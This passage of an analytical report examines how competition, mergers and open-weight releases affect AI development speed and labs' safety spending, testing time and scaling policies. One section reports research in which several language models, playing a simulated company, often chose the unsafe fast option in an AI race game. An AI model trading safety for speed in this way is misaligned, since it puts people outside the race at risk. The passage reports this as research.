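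They tested this on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Since successful innovation can raise margins, they also used policy changes, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations, that altered competition for other reasons. They found the inverted U, with innovation highest at about the level of competition in a typical industry. But when Aamir Rafique Hashmi repeated the exercise in 2013 with American manufacturers, innovation declined slightly as competition increased, with no clear peak.

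The inverted U therefore isn't a reliable rule, and trying to place the AI industry on it would be a mistake. The British industries were broad, with around 18 listed companies each, so they are a poor guide to what happens when three companies become one. The mechanism in the model is more useful than the curve, because it concerns companies that are closely matched and so have the most to gain by pulling ahead of each other. The leading AI developers are in that position, and merging them would remove that motive.

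### What happened in other industries

Studies of particular industries address the question more directly, because some estimate what would have happened with fewer competitors. The best known result supports Schumpeter. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon studied personal computer processors, where Intel's only serious rival was AMD, using data from 1993 to 2004. They estimated a model in which the two companies set prices and research spending while customers decide when to upgrade, and then simulated the industry without AMD. In the simulation, Intel's processors improved 4.2 percent faster, but higher prices cost consumers $12 billion a year.

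Without AMD, Intel would have kept innovating because processors last for years. Its main competitor would have been the processors it had already sold, so it could have sold new ones only by making them clearly better. AI companies mostly sell subscriptions and usage, and those customers go on paying even if the model stays the same. This pressure to improve would therefore be weaker for a pooled AI project. It wouldn't disappear, because people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them for free, and the project would have to offer them something better.

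Mitsuru Igami's work on hard disks supports Arrow. In the 1980s, manufacturers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, and newcomers adopted the smaller drive faster than established companies did. Igami estimated a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998 to find out why. The established companies could develop the new drives more cheaply and had good reason to introduce them before the newcomers did. They still held back because the new drives would take sales from their old ones, and this reluctance accounted for at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between the two groups.

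Igami and Kosuke Uetake later studied mergers in the same industry, which shrank from about a dozen manufacturers to three between 1996 and 2016. This is probably the most relevant of the industry studies, since it looks at companies that merged. In the estimated model, the incentive to innovate rises with the number of companies up to about three and then levels off. If AI were similar, merging five labs into three would barely change their incentive to innovate, but merging three into one would weaken it considerably. But disk makers were improving a fairly well-understood product, and their engineers were not close to automating their own jobs.

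Either side can cite the Bell System, AT&T's American telephone monopoly. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor with the security of a monopolist's income. In 1956, Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. Martin Watzinger and three coauthors compared later citations of these patents with citations of similar patents that other companies owned. They found that other companies built more on Bell's inventions after the settlement, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the market, the free licenses made no measurable difference.

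For AI, this suggests that a pooled project could slow progress elsewhere if other companies couldn't use its discoveries or sell what they made with them. It is weaker evidence about how fast the project itself would go. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer studied the 1984 breakup of the Bell System, which is closer to the reverse of a merger, and found that American telecommunications innovation increased and became more varied afterwards. AI differs in that a frontier training run may need a large part of a lab's chips, whereas a telephone network in the 1980s didn't need most of the industry's equipment for a single experiment.

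Taken at face value, these results suggest that a merger's effect on incentives is small in one industry and substantial in others. None of them includes a gain as large as the 73 percent in the pooling calculation. So the disagreement about a merged project's speed is mostly about whether the square root rule is roughly right and how much merging would reduce productivity. Neither has been measured for AI.

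### How China might respond

A single Western project would still have Chinese competitors. Davidson and Hadshar think China might respond by pooling its own developers, and might do it faster or more efficiently than the United States. It could also try harder to steal the project's model weights. If that happened, the American lead might stay the same or shrink while both countries developed AI faster.

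Readers questioned why China would react to the merger itself rather than to the capabilities it produced. One of the authors answered that if the US government put everything it had into one project, China would take this as a signal that advanced AI mattered more than it had thought and that America meant to dominate it. A reader suggested that China might react differently if the project's purpose was to make AI safe. The author agreed but thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

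China has fewer chips to pool. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. If the five American developers used less than half of the world total, that total was above 12 million H100-equivalents, and the Chinese share was above 600,000. A Chinese project that gathered all of it could have been about as large as SpaceXAI, or somewhat larger. (Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which ownership figures leave out.)

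However, pooling could help China more in relative terms. Under the square root rule, the gain depends on how divided the computing power was beforehand. Six equal Chinese developers would become 2.4 times as fast by merging, compared with 1.87 times for the five Americans. The Chinese developers would start with much less computing power, so this wouldn't be enough to overtake an American project of the same efficiency. But if the American project lost half of its productivity to bureaucracy and the Chinese one didn't, pooling would slow the American frontier and speed up its closest competitor, which would shrink the American lead.

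## What open release does to control and to speed

Open release means publishing model weights or research findings so that others can build on them, which lets developers pool what they know without merging. It is the most direct way to let more people use AI. It is much less clear whether open release also makes the frontier advance faster, partly because people call several different things "open."

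### Weights, capability findings and safety findings

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Almost all releases near the frontier are open weights only. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires.

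Someone with a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but doesn't learn how to train a better one. Training a better one requires capability findings, such as a new architecture or training method, and enough computing power to use them. Safety findings, such as a better test for deception, barely affect who controls AI.

| What a developer publishes | Who can build frontier AI | Who can use the model | Who can stop its use |
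|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Little change | Anyone with enough hardware | Nobody, once others have copies |
| Capability findings | More of the developers with enough computing power | Little change until others build their own | Harder, because there are more builders to stop |
| Safety findings | No change | No change | No change |

A developer can publish any of these without the others. For example, according to Planned Obsolescence, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would open nearly all AI research to everyone but keep the weights secured.

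Releasing weights is also permanent. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." The US government could take Fable 5 off the market, but no government could recall every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Safety findings can still affect speed. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and the method then helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. In Gan's model, labs also race harder when safety research becomes more productive or when they spend more on it. A 25 percent improvement in productivity therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe to 66 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would reach if labs didn't change speed.

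### Why openness might speed progress or slow it

Discussions of open release usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. This speeds research because organizations stop repeating each other's work and can build on each other's results. Publication could therefore give labs some of the benefits of merging without the bureaucracy, although they would still have separate chips.

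On the other hand, a company that has to share its discoveries earns less from them, so it may spend less on research. Bostrom thinks companies would still get some reward. Copying takes time, so whoever has an idea first profits from it for a while. Companies also need to do their own research to understand other people's, and many of the best researchers prefer employers that let them publish.

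The effect of open release on speed depends on whether one lab chooses to publish or a rule requires every lab to. When one lab publishes voluntarily, its rivals get the findings and keep their own incentives, so progress plausibly speeds up. A general rule also spreads findings but weakens everyone's incentives, and Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He expected only a modest effect on speed in either case, but he wrote before developers spent billions of dollars on a model and needed to earn the money back.

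Dean Ball argued, in discussing release delays, that developers recover much of a model's cost before rivals catch up. *Open-source communism* (2026) reports that he thinks open-weight models are inherently "decelerationist," but objects that software has historically behaved differently from traditional markets.

Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until a free equivalent appears. If the equivalent appears after six months, the developer makes a $2 billion profit. If it appears after three, the developer loses $1 billion, and investors will be reluctant to pay for the next model.

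But a free equivalent also gives the developer a reason to hurry. Once the old model earns little, the developer loses little by replacing it, so Arrow's replacement effect mostly disappears. Open competition could therefore speed up a developer that still profits from each new model and slow down one that doesn't. Customers' willingness to pay for the best model helps the leading developers keep profiting from new ones. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks while open ones catch up.

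Bostrom worried more that openness would shrink the leading developer's lead than that it would change the average speed of progress. When everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the frontier. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of a system is ready. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead can't. Openness could therefore make a takeoff harder to slow, even if it had hardly changed the pace beforehand.

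### If labs shared everything at once

In Gan's model, by contrast, immediately sharing every capability finding leaves no lab with a lead to protect, so labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule (Proposition 3).

All the labs then work from one shared frontier, and its speed depends on z, the average share of computing power they give to capability research. They reach the end of the takeoff period together, at time T(z), after a cumulative hazard H(z). Each of the N labs has the payoff

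U = e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N)

The first factor is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and the second discounts profits that arrive later. The last is what a lab expects to earn, which is its own value B plus an equal chance of winning the prize Π.

Now suppose a lab is considering cutting its research enough to delay it by one month if it worked alone. V is again the reduction in hazard from a month's delay.

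1. With separate frontiers, the lab would fall behind its rivals. With a shared frontier, every lab slows by the same amount, so the lab's chance of winning the prize stays at 1/N and the contest gives it no reason to hurry.
2. The cut lowers the industry's hazard by V/N, as it would with separate frontiers.
3. With separate frontiers, the lab's profits would arrive a whole month later, at a cost of r. The shared frontier moves by only one Nth of a month, so the cost is r/N.
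4. The lab accepts the delay if V/N ≥ r/N, which means V ≥ r.

This is the same condition as under a common rule, so average research also falls to 0.06 percent of computing power. Removing only the contest would leave average research at 0.33 percent, because each lab would still consider only its own share of the danger.

Openness slows these labs because they fear a catastrophe, and not because research has stopped paying, as in Ball's argument. Labs that saw little danger would still want to arrive sooner, and sharing their findings would help them do it. (The model leaves out this gain from pooling, since it averages the labs' research instead of adding it up.)

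Gan lists three reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. One is delay. A lab that publishes its findings months after making them has a head start during those months, so part of the contest returns. With Gan's numbers, arriving four months before two equally matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 40 percent.

Labs also keep research private, which gives them a reason to race on whatever they haven't shared. This is a serious gap between the formal model and today's open-weight releases, because a lab can publish an AI system's weights without revealing much of how it was trained. Proposition 3 is about research findings, so it gives little reason to expect that publishing more weights would slow anyone down.

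The remaining problem is foreign rivals, which Gan's model doesn't include. American labs might lose the incentive to race each other but still race Chinese labs that read everything they publish. Fortune (2025) reported that one reason OpenAI had given for not releasing open models was that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own. Knowledge now also flows from Chinese developers to American labs, because Chinese developers release the best open weights.

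### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka found a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3. The lag grows every day until the next open release, so it was only 64 days when the model's weights came out on November 4. Earlier lags at launch were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, so there is no obvious trend.

Three months is near the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. The longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance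 from just four months ago*.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figure may be more accurate.

Analysts disagree on whether the gap is growing. The same comparison puts the gap at its smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds that it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, with DeepSeek's previous model, and then shrank to between two and three and a half months. DeepSeek released the two models within about a month of each other, so the trend depends heavily on which model and which index an analyst starts from.

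Followers can also catch up when the leaders publish nothing, for example by training on the outputs of rival products. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from conversations with Claude. Keeping weights and findings secret therefore only partly protects a lead, and some of the catching up that seems to result from openness would happen anyway.

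### What developers did after DeepSeek-R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. A week later, Sam Altman called the new competition "invigorating" and said "we will pull up some releases," The Hill reported. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, according to Epoch AI's data.

This probably wasn't much of a direct effect on the frontier. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* pointed out that OpenAI had already unveiled o3. On January 17, before R1 came out, Altman said that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, and it arrived on schedule. Even a release that does come early only gets the model to the public sooner, without changing when the lab built it.

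Spending didn't fall either. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, as investors worried that cheap models would reduce the demand for chips. Eight days later, Alphabet announced about $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, up from about $53 billion the year before. Meta had planned $60 to $65 billion and raised this to $64 to $72 billion in April. These figures are evidence against the idea that a strong open model makes the leaders give up. But R1 may not have made anyone spend more, because companies plan data centers long in advance and Meta had announced its original plan before Nvidia's shares fell.

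The clearest reaction was more openness. Within two weeks, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025), and in August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Several Chinese developers also opened their models, including Baidu, which cited DeepSeek as a motive. But in April 2026, Epoch AI described Alibaba as tilting toward closed releases and Meta as backing away from open ones.

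### Free weights and scarce chips

Free weights are much less useful to people without chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so a user needs 18 H100s just to hold the model in memory. Most people will rent that hardware from a company that can refuse to serve them. The original developer loses its power over who uses the model, and cloud companies gain some of it.

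Chips matter even more for building frontier AI. Bostrom argues that if algorithms are public, influence depends more on computing power, which people can buy and governments can partly control. Openness would then favor those who are already rich or powerful over a small group that happens to make a discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so if equally good weights and methods were freely available, they would have little that the companies they rent from lacked.

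Bostrom also describes a case where openness favors small groups instead. If all research is secret, a lab has to make every discovery itself, which favors large labs. But a small group might win by supplying the last insight if everything else is public. Whether openness favors chip owners depends on whether hardware or ideas are scarcer. Epoch AI concludes that computing power matters most for competing at the frontier, which suggests that hardware is scarcer for now.

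Some of the companies that defend open weights would benefit from this shift. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi points out that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Amazon, which rents out computing power, and AMD, which makes chips, both signed an industry letter for open weights that Microsoft (2026) published. The letter may still be right that open weights strengthen competition, but competition among model developers could increase while the chip market stays as concentrated as before.

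### Telling a faster frontier from faster followers

The lag can't show whether open release speeds up the frontier, because it only compares followers with leaders. If it fell from 120 days to 90, the followers might have sped up or the leaders might have slowed down. To learn the effect of open release, researchers would have to measure the leaders' progress and find out what caused it.

A first step in measuring how open release affects speed is to find out where the leading labs get their methods. The labs know, for example, whether they adopted DeepSeek's less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning and how much computing power it saved. If published methods account for a large part of their gains, open release speeds up progress at the frontier, but if nearly all the gains come from private research, publication mostly helps the labs behind them.

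Unexpected releases would help measure the effect of competition. R1 was especially strong in mathematics and programming, so if it spurred the leading developers to move faster, their progress afterwards should have sped up more in those areas than in others. OpenAI was already concentrating on reasoning, which makes this comparison less reliable, but a series of such releases in different areas would be more informative than one.

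Ball's argument needs financial evidence that closed developers lose revenue whenever an open equivalent appears and then cut their research budgets. If they lost revenue but spent more on the next model, open weights would be speeding up frontier development. If they only released finished models earlier, customers would get them sooner, but the frontier inside the labs would advance no faster.

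## How competition affects spending on safety

Many people want AI to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Whether it keeps up also depends on how much safety work developers do, which competition could change.

Safety effort can mean the amount of money, staff and computing power a developer gives to safety, the share of its resources this represents, or the time it allows for testing a model. These measures can move in opposite directions, so a lab and its critics can use accurate figures to support opposite claims about whether safety effort has grown. Suppose a lab spends $500 million of a $10 billion budget on safety and tests each model for twelve weeks. A year later it spends $900 million of a $30 billion budget and tests each model for four weeks. The amount has risen by 80 percent, but the share has fallen from 5 to 3 percent and testing time has fallen by two-thirds.

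The amount a lab spends on safety matters most if safety discoveries carry over from one model to the next, because the lab pays for each discovery only once. The share of its spending that goes to safety matters more if every advance in capability creates new problems. Extra money can't always make up for lost time. Anthropic (2026) described supporting a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

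### How rivals can lower or raise safety effort

Theoretical race models, such as that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, mostly concern the share of resources that firms devote to safety, which falls as they move resources to speed. Competition could also lower the total amount spent on safety by reducing profits. But it has attracted enormous investment to AI, so the amount may well rise while the share falls. Competition probably threatens testing time more than either the share or the amount. Testing comes just before release, when a delay costs revenue almost immediately, and a team that is already late can catch up by shortening it.

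Competition can also raise safety effort if somebody rewards safety. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts will pay more for one that doesn't leak customers' data, so developers have a reason to compete on reliability. A regulator can require tests before a sale, which removes the advantage of skipping them. Insurers could charge careful developers less, but only if they can price the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from corporate policies, so lower premiums may be slow to arrive.

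Customers mainly reward safety they can see and benefit from. They have little reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Competition could therefore lead the same company to spend more on reliability and less on reducing catastrophic risk, and a single figure for its safety budget would not show the change.

### Deploying too early and waiting too long

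Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have an AI system that might be unsafe. Each firm can deploy its system now or first spend a period testing it, which gives an imperfect signal of whether it is safe. Deploying the system shows for certain whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe system, but it may already have done harm. A firm that deploys first wins a larger share of the market.

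If the tests are perfect, early deployment teaches nobody anything extra. The model also assumes that untested deployment loses money at first, so the two firms would earn most in total by waiting. Some invented numbers show why they might not wait:

1. Deploying early costs a firm 1 on average.
2. If both systems turn out to be safe, the firms later divide a market worth 10. They get 5 each if they entered together, or 7 and 3 if one went first.
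3. Going first is therefore worth an extra 2, but only when both systems are safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, a firm with a safe one gets the whole market anyway.
4. Each system has a 60 percent chance of being safe. If these chances are independent, both are safe 36 percent of the time. Going first then gains a firm 0.72 on average, which is less than the cost of 1, so both firms wait.
5. If the systems are so similar that they are always safe or unsafe together, both are safe 60 percent of the time. Going first now gains 1.2, so both firms deploy early. Neither gets ahead, and each has lost 1 for nothing.

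Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the firms' technologies become more alike. The second condition is worrying for frontier AI, where a few labs train similar models on similar data.

When tests are poor, similarity between the firms' systems can also delay deployment. Each firm can learn from its rival's launch whether its own system is safe, so each would prefer the other to go first. Sometimes only one firm deploys, or neither does, although the two would earn more in total if both did. In the model, as the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, premature deployment gives way to this waiting, and eventually neither firm would deploy early even if they cooperated. So competition cuts testing short mainly for systems that firms already think are fairly safe, though the firms may be wrong.

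Choi and colleagues also calculate that a firm should pay for the same fraction of the harm as it captures of the benefits. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm captures a quarter of the benefits and should be liable for a quarter of the harm. This aligns the firms' joint interests with society's, but the firms may still race each other. Preventing that requires a smaller first-mover advantage, more varied technology or direct regulation.

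### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race like this by pairing participants online and having each play a technology company. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338.

In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was further ahead when the race ended won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

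Only the winner could lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers' formulas give the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
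|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, such a player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, the player does best by matching the rival's choice, which makes this a coordination game.

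After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other groups. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they didn't. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a gambling task before the race, didn't predict their choices either.

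The lower-risk group did choose Unsafe more often, but that comparison is weak. The researchers added this group later, after the first two groups' behavior surprised them, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

In exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This is what one would expect in a coordination game, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the planned type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the link was about half as strong as in the comparable exploratory model and narrowly missed statistical significance.

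The effect of falling behind, named in the paper's title, depended on what the players had just chosen. When both had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe next, so players who were behind took more risks. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

The experiment can't show how much competition itself reduces safety, because every participant had one rival and there was no comparison group of people developing the technology alone. The danger also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt people who had no part in the race. Some players might be more careful with other people's lives than with £2, but a company might be less careful.

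### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

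Similar averages can come from very different behavior. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best strategy according to the payoff table. People differed much more from one another, and their choices depended mainly on what their rival had just done. Claude Sonnet 5 was the model closest to humans in this respect.

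When the researchers described the company's executive in the prompt as risk-seeking instead of cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A figure of 17 or 83 percent therefore doesn't show a model's settled attitude to safety.

Some models may not have followed the game. A model that has lost track of who is ahead can still give a plausible answer of "Safe" or "Unsafe". In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. It was not one of the seven models, and larger models may do better.

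Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding rivals didn't steadily increase risk-taking, although the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players. Neither experiment is a good guide to how a company would behave, since a company has investors and lawyers and would be risking years of work.

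### Staff and computing power for safety

AI companies publish little about what they spend on safety. The best known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

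Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's chips would have shrunk, because the promise covered a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 and the company has added many more since.

Staff numbers are just as patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That is one former employee's count, and people disagree about which jobs qualify. The count wouldn't include engineers who stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, though they do safety work too.

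Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated in a 2024 article in Science that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics. Publications are a poor measure of spending, especially now that labs publish less, but the gap between 3 percent and a third is too large for measurement problems alone to explain.

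These figures suggest that safety gets a small share, but they don't show that competition is the reason. The conflict over OpenAI's safety team came within months of the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, and the team's leaders may have left for reasons that had little to do with rivals.

### Time for testing

There is better evidence that testing has become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had fitted its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

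That explanation is at least partly plausible. Software can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a small update needs less examination than a new generation of models. OpenAI now releases models far more often than in 2023, so the average time per release would have fallen even if testing had stayed just as careful. But automated tests can only find dangers that someone has thought to test for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

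### When a rival has weaker safeguards

In April 2025, shortly after those reports, as The Decoder noted, OpenAI published a new version of its main safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* included a section on what the company might do if another developer released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that its own precautions would then prevent less harm, since people could use the other system instead. If it could rigorously confirm that this had happened, it might lower its requirements, on three conditions:

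- the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI would publicly acknowledge it
- OpenAI's safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's, and it would share information to prove this

The last condition limits how far standards could fall. If two companies both followed it, neither could use the other as an excuse to go lower, since each would have to stay safer than the other. But both could still lower their standards to just above those of a third company without such a rule. OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

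Anthropic similarly reserved the right, in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy, to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. So both companies' promises always depended partly on what rivals did.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic made the industry's best known unilateral commitment, promising to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to do the latter alone.

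Its main argument was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." But in Gan's model, one lab's restraint noticeably reduces the risk even without a common rule.

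Anthropic will still delay development in two situations:

1. It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

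Competition puts the most pressure on safety in a close race with a careless rival, which neither situation covers. With five large American developers and several strong Chinese ones, clear evidence of a safe lead will be rare. The second commitment lapses if even one relevant competitor can't show that its risks are contained.

Anthropic cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, but it also gave other reasons. It had found its capability thresholds hard to apply, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had done less than it hoped. Some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels looked impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organization RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states would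 probably require help from the national security community.

Dropping the promise didn't immediately lower Anthropic's safety effort. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that the company kept all its existing protections and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor's better protection if doing so would cost it no more than it cost the competitor. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must now both approve. In the autumn, the company delayed a training run, though no rule required it to.

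Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting such promises from any lab. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the February decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers said more than a thousand people signed it within a week. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, so one can infer little from a signature about how fast the signer wants AI to advance.

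### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top," in which developers copy each other's precautions, and this partly happened. Within a few months of the policy's first version in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic says some companies have also added filters similar to its own that block help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) now have safety frameworks.

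Competition only partly explains why AI companies publish safety frameworks. The idea came from the evaluation group METR, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. More than a dozen companies published frameworks after promising governments at the 2024 Seoul summit that they would. California, New York and the European Union have since made some of this compulsory, so a company that publishes a framework today may simply be obeying the law.

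A safety framework is also easier to copy than the protections it describes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would have scored 52 percent, so developers had not adopted many of the better practices their competitors were already using.

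The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, suggests some improvement. In December 2024, a panel of experts gave Anthropic a C and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI had a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were around D. Competition hardly weakened during that year. But the institute changed its criteria between editions, and the grades depend partly on how much a company publishes. The institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it isn't a neutral judge, though its low grades agree with the framework ratings.

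On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises. This is riskier for a company than publishing a policy, because outsiders may find something embarrassing. If rivals adopt this newer practice without a legal obligation, that would be better evidence of a race to the top than another framework.

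### Evidence from biology and medicine

Researchers in other fields have measured the effect of competition on quality more directly. *Race to the Bottom*, a 2025 paper by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in a public database, which records objective measures of quality, such as how well each structure fits the experimental data.

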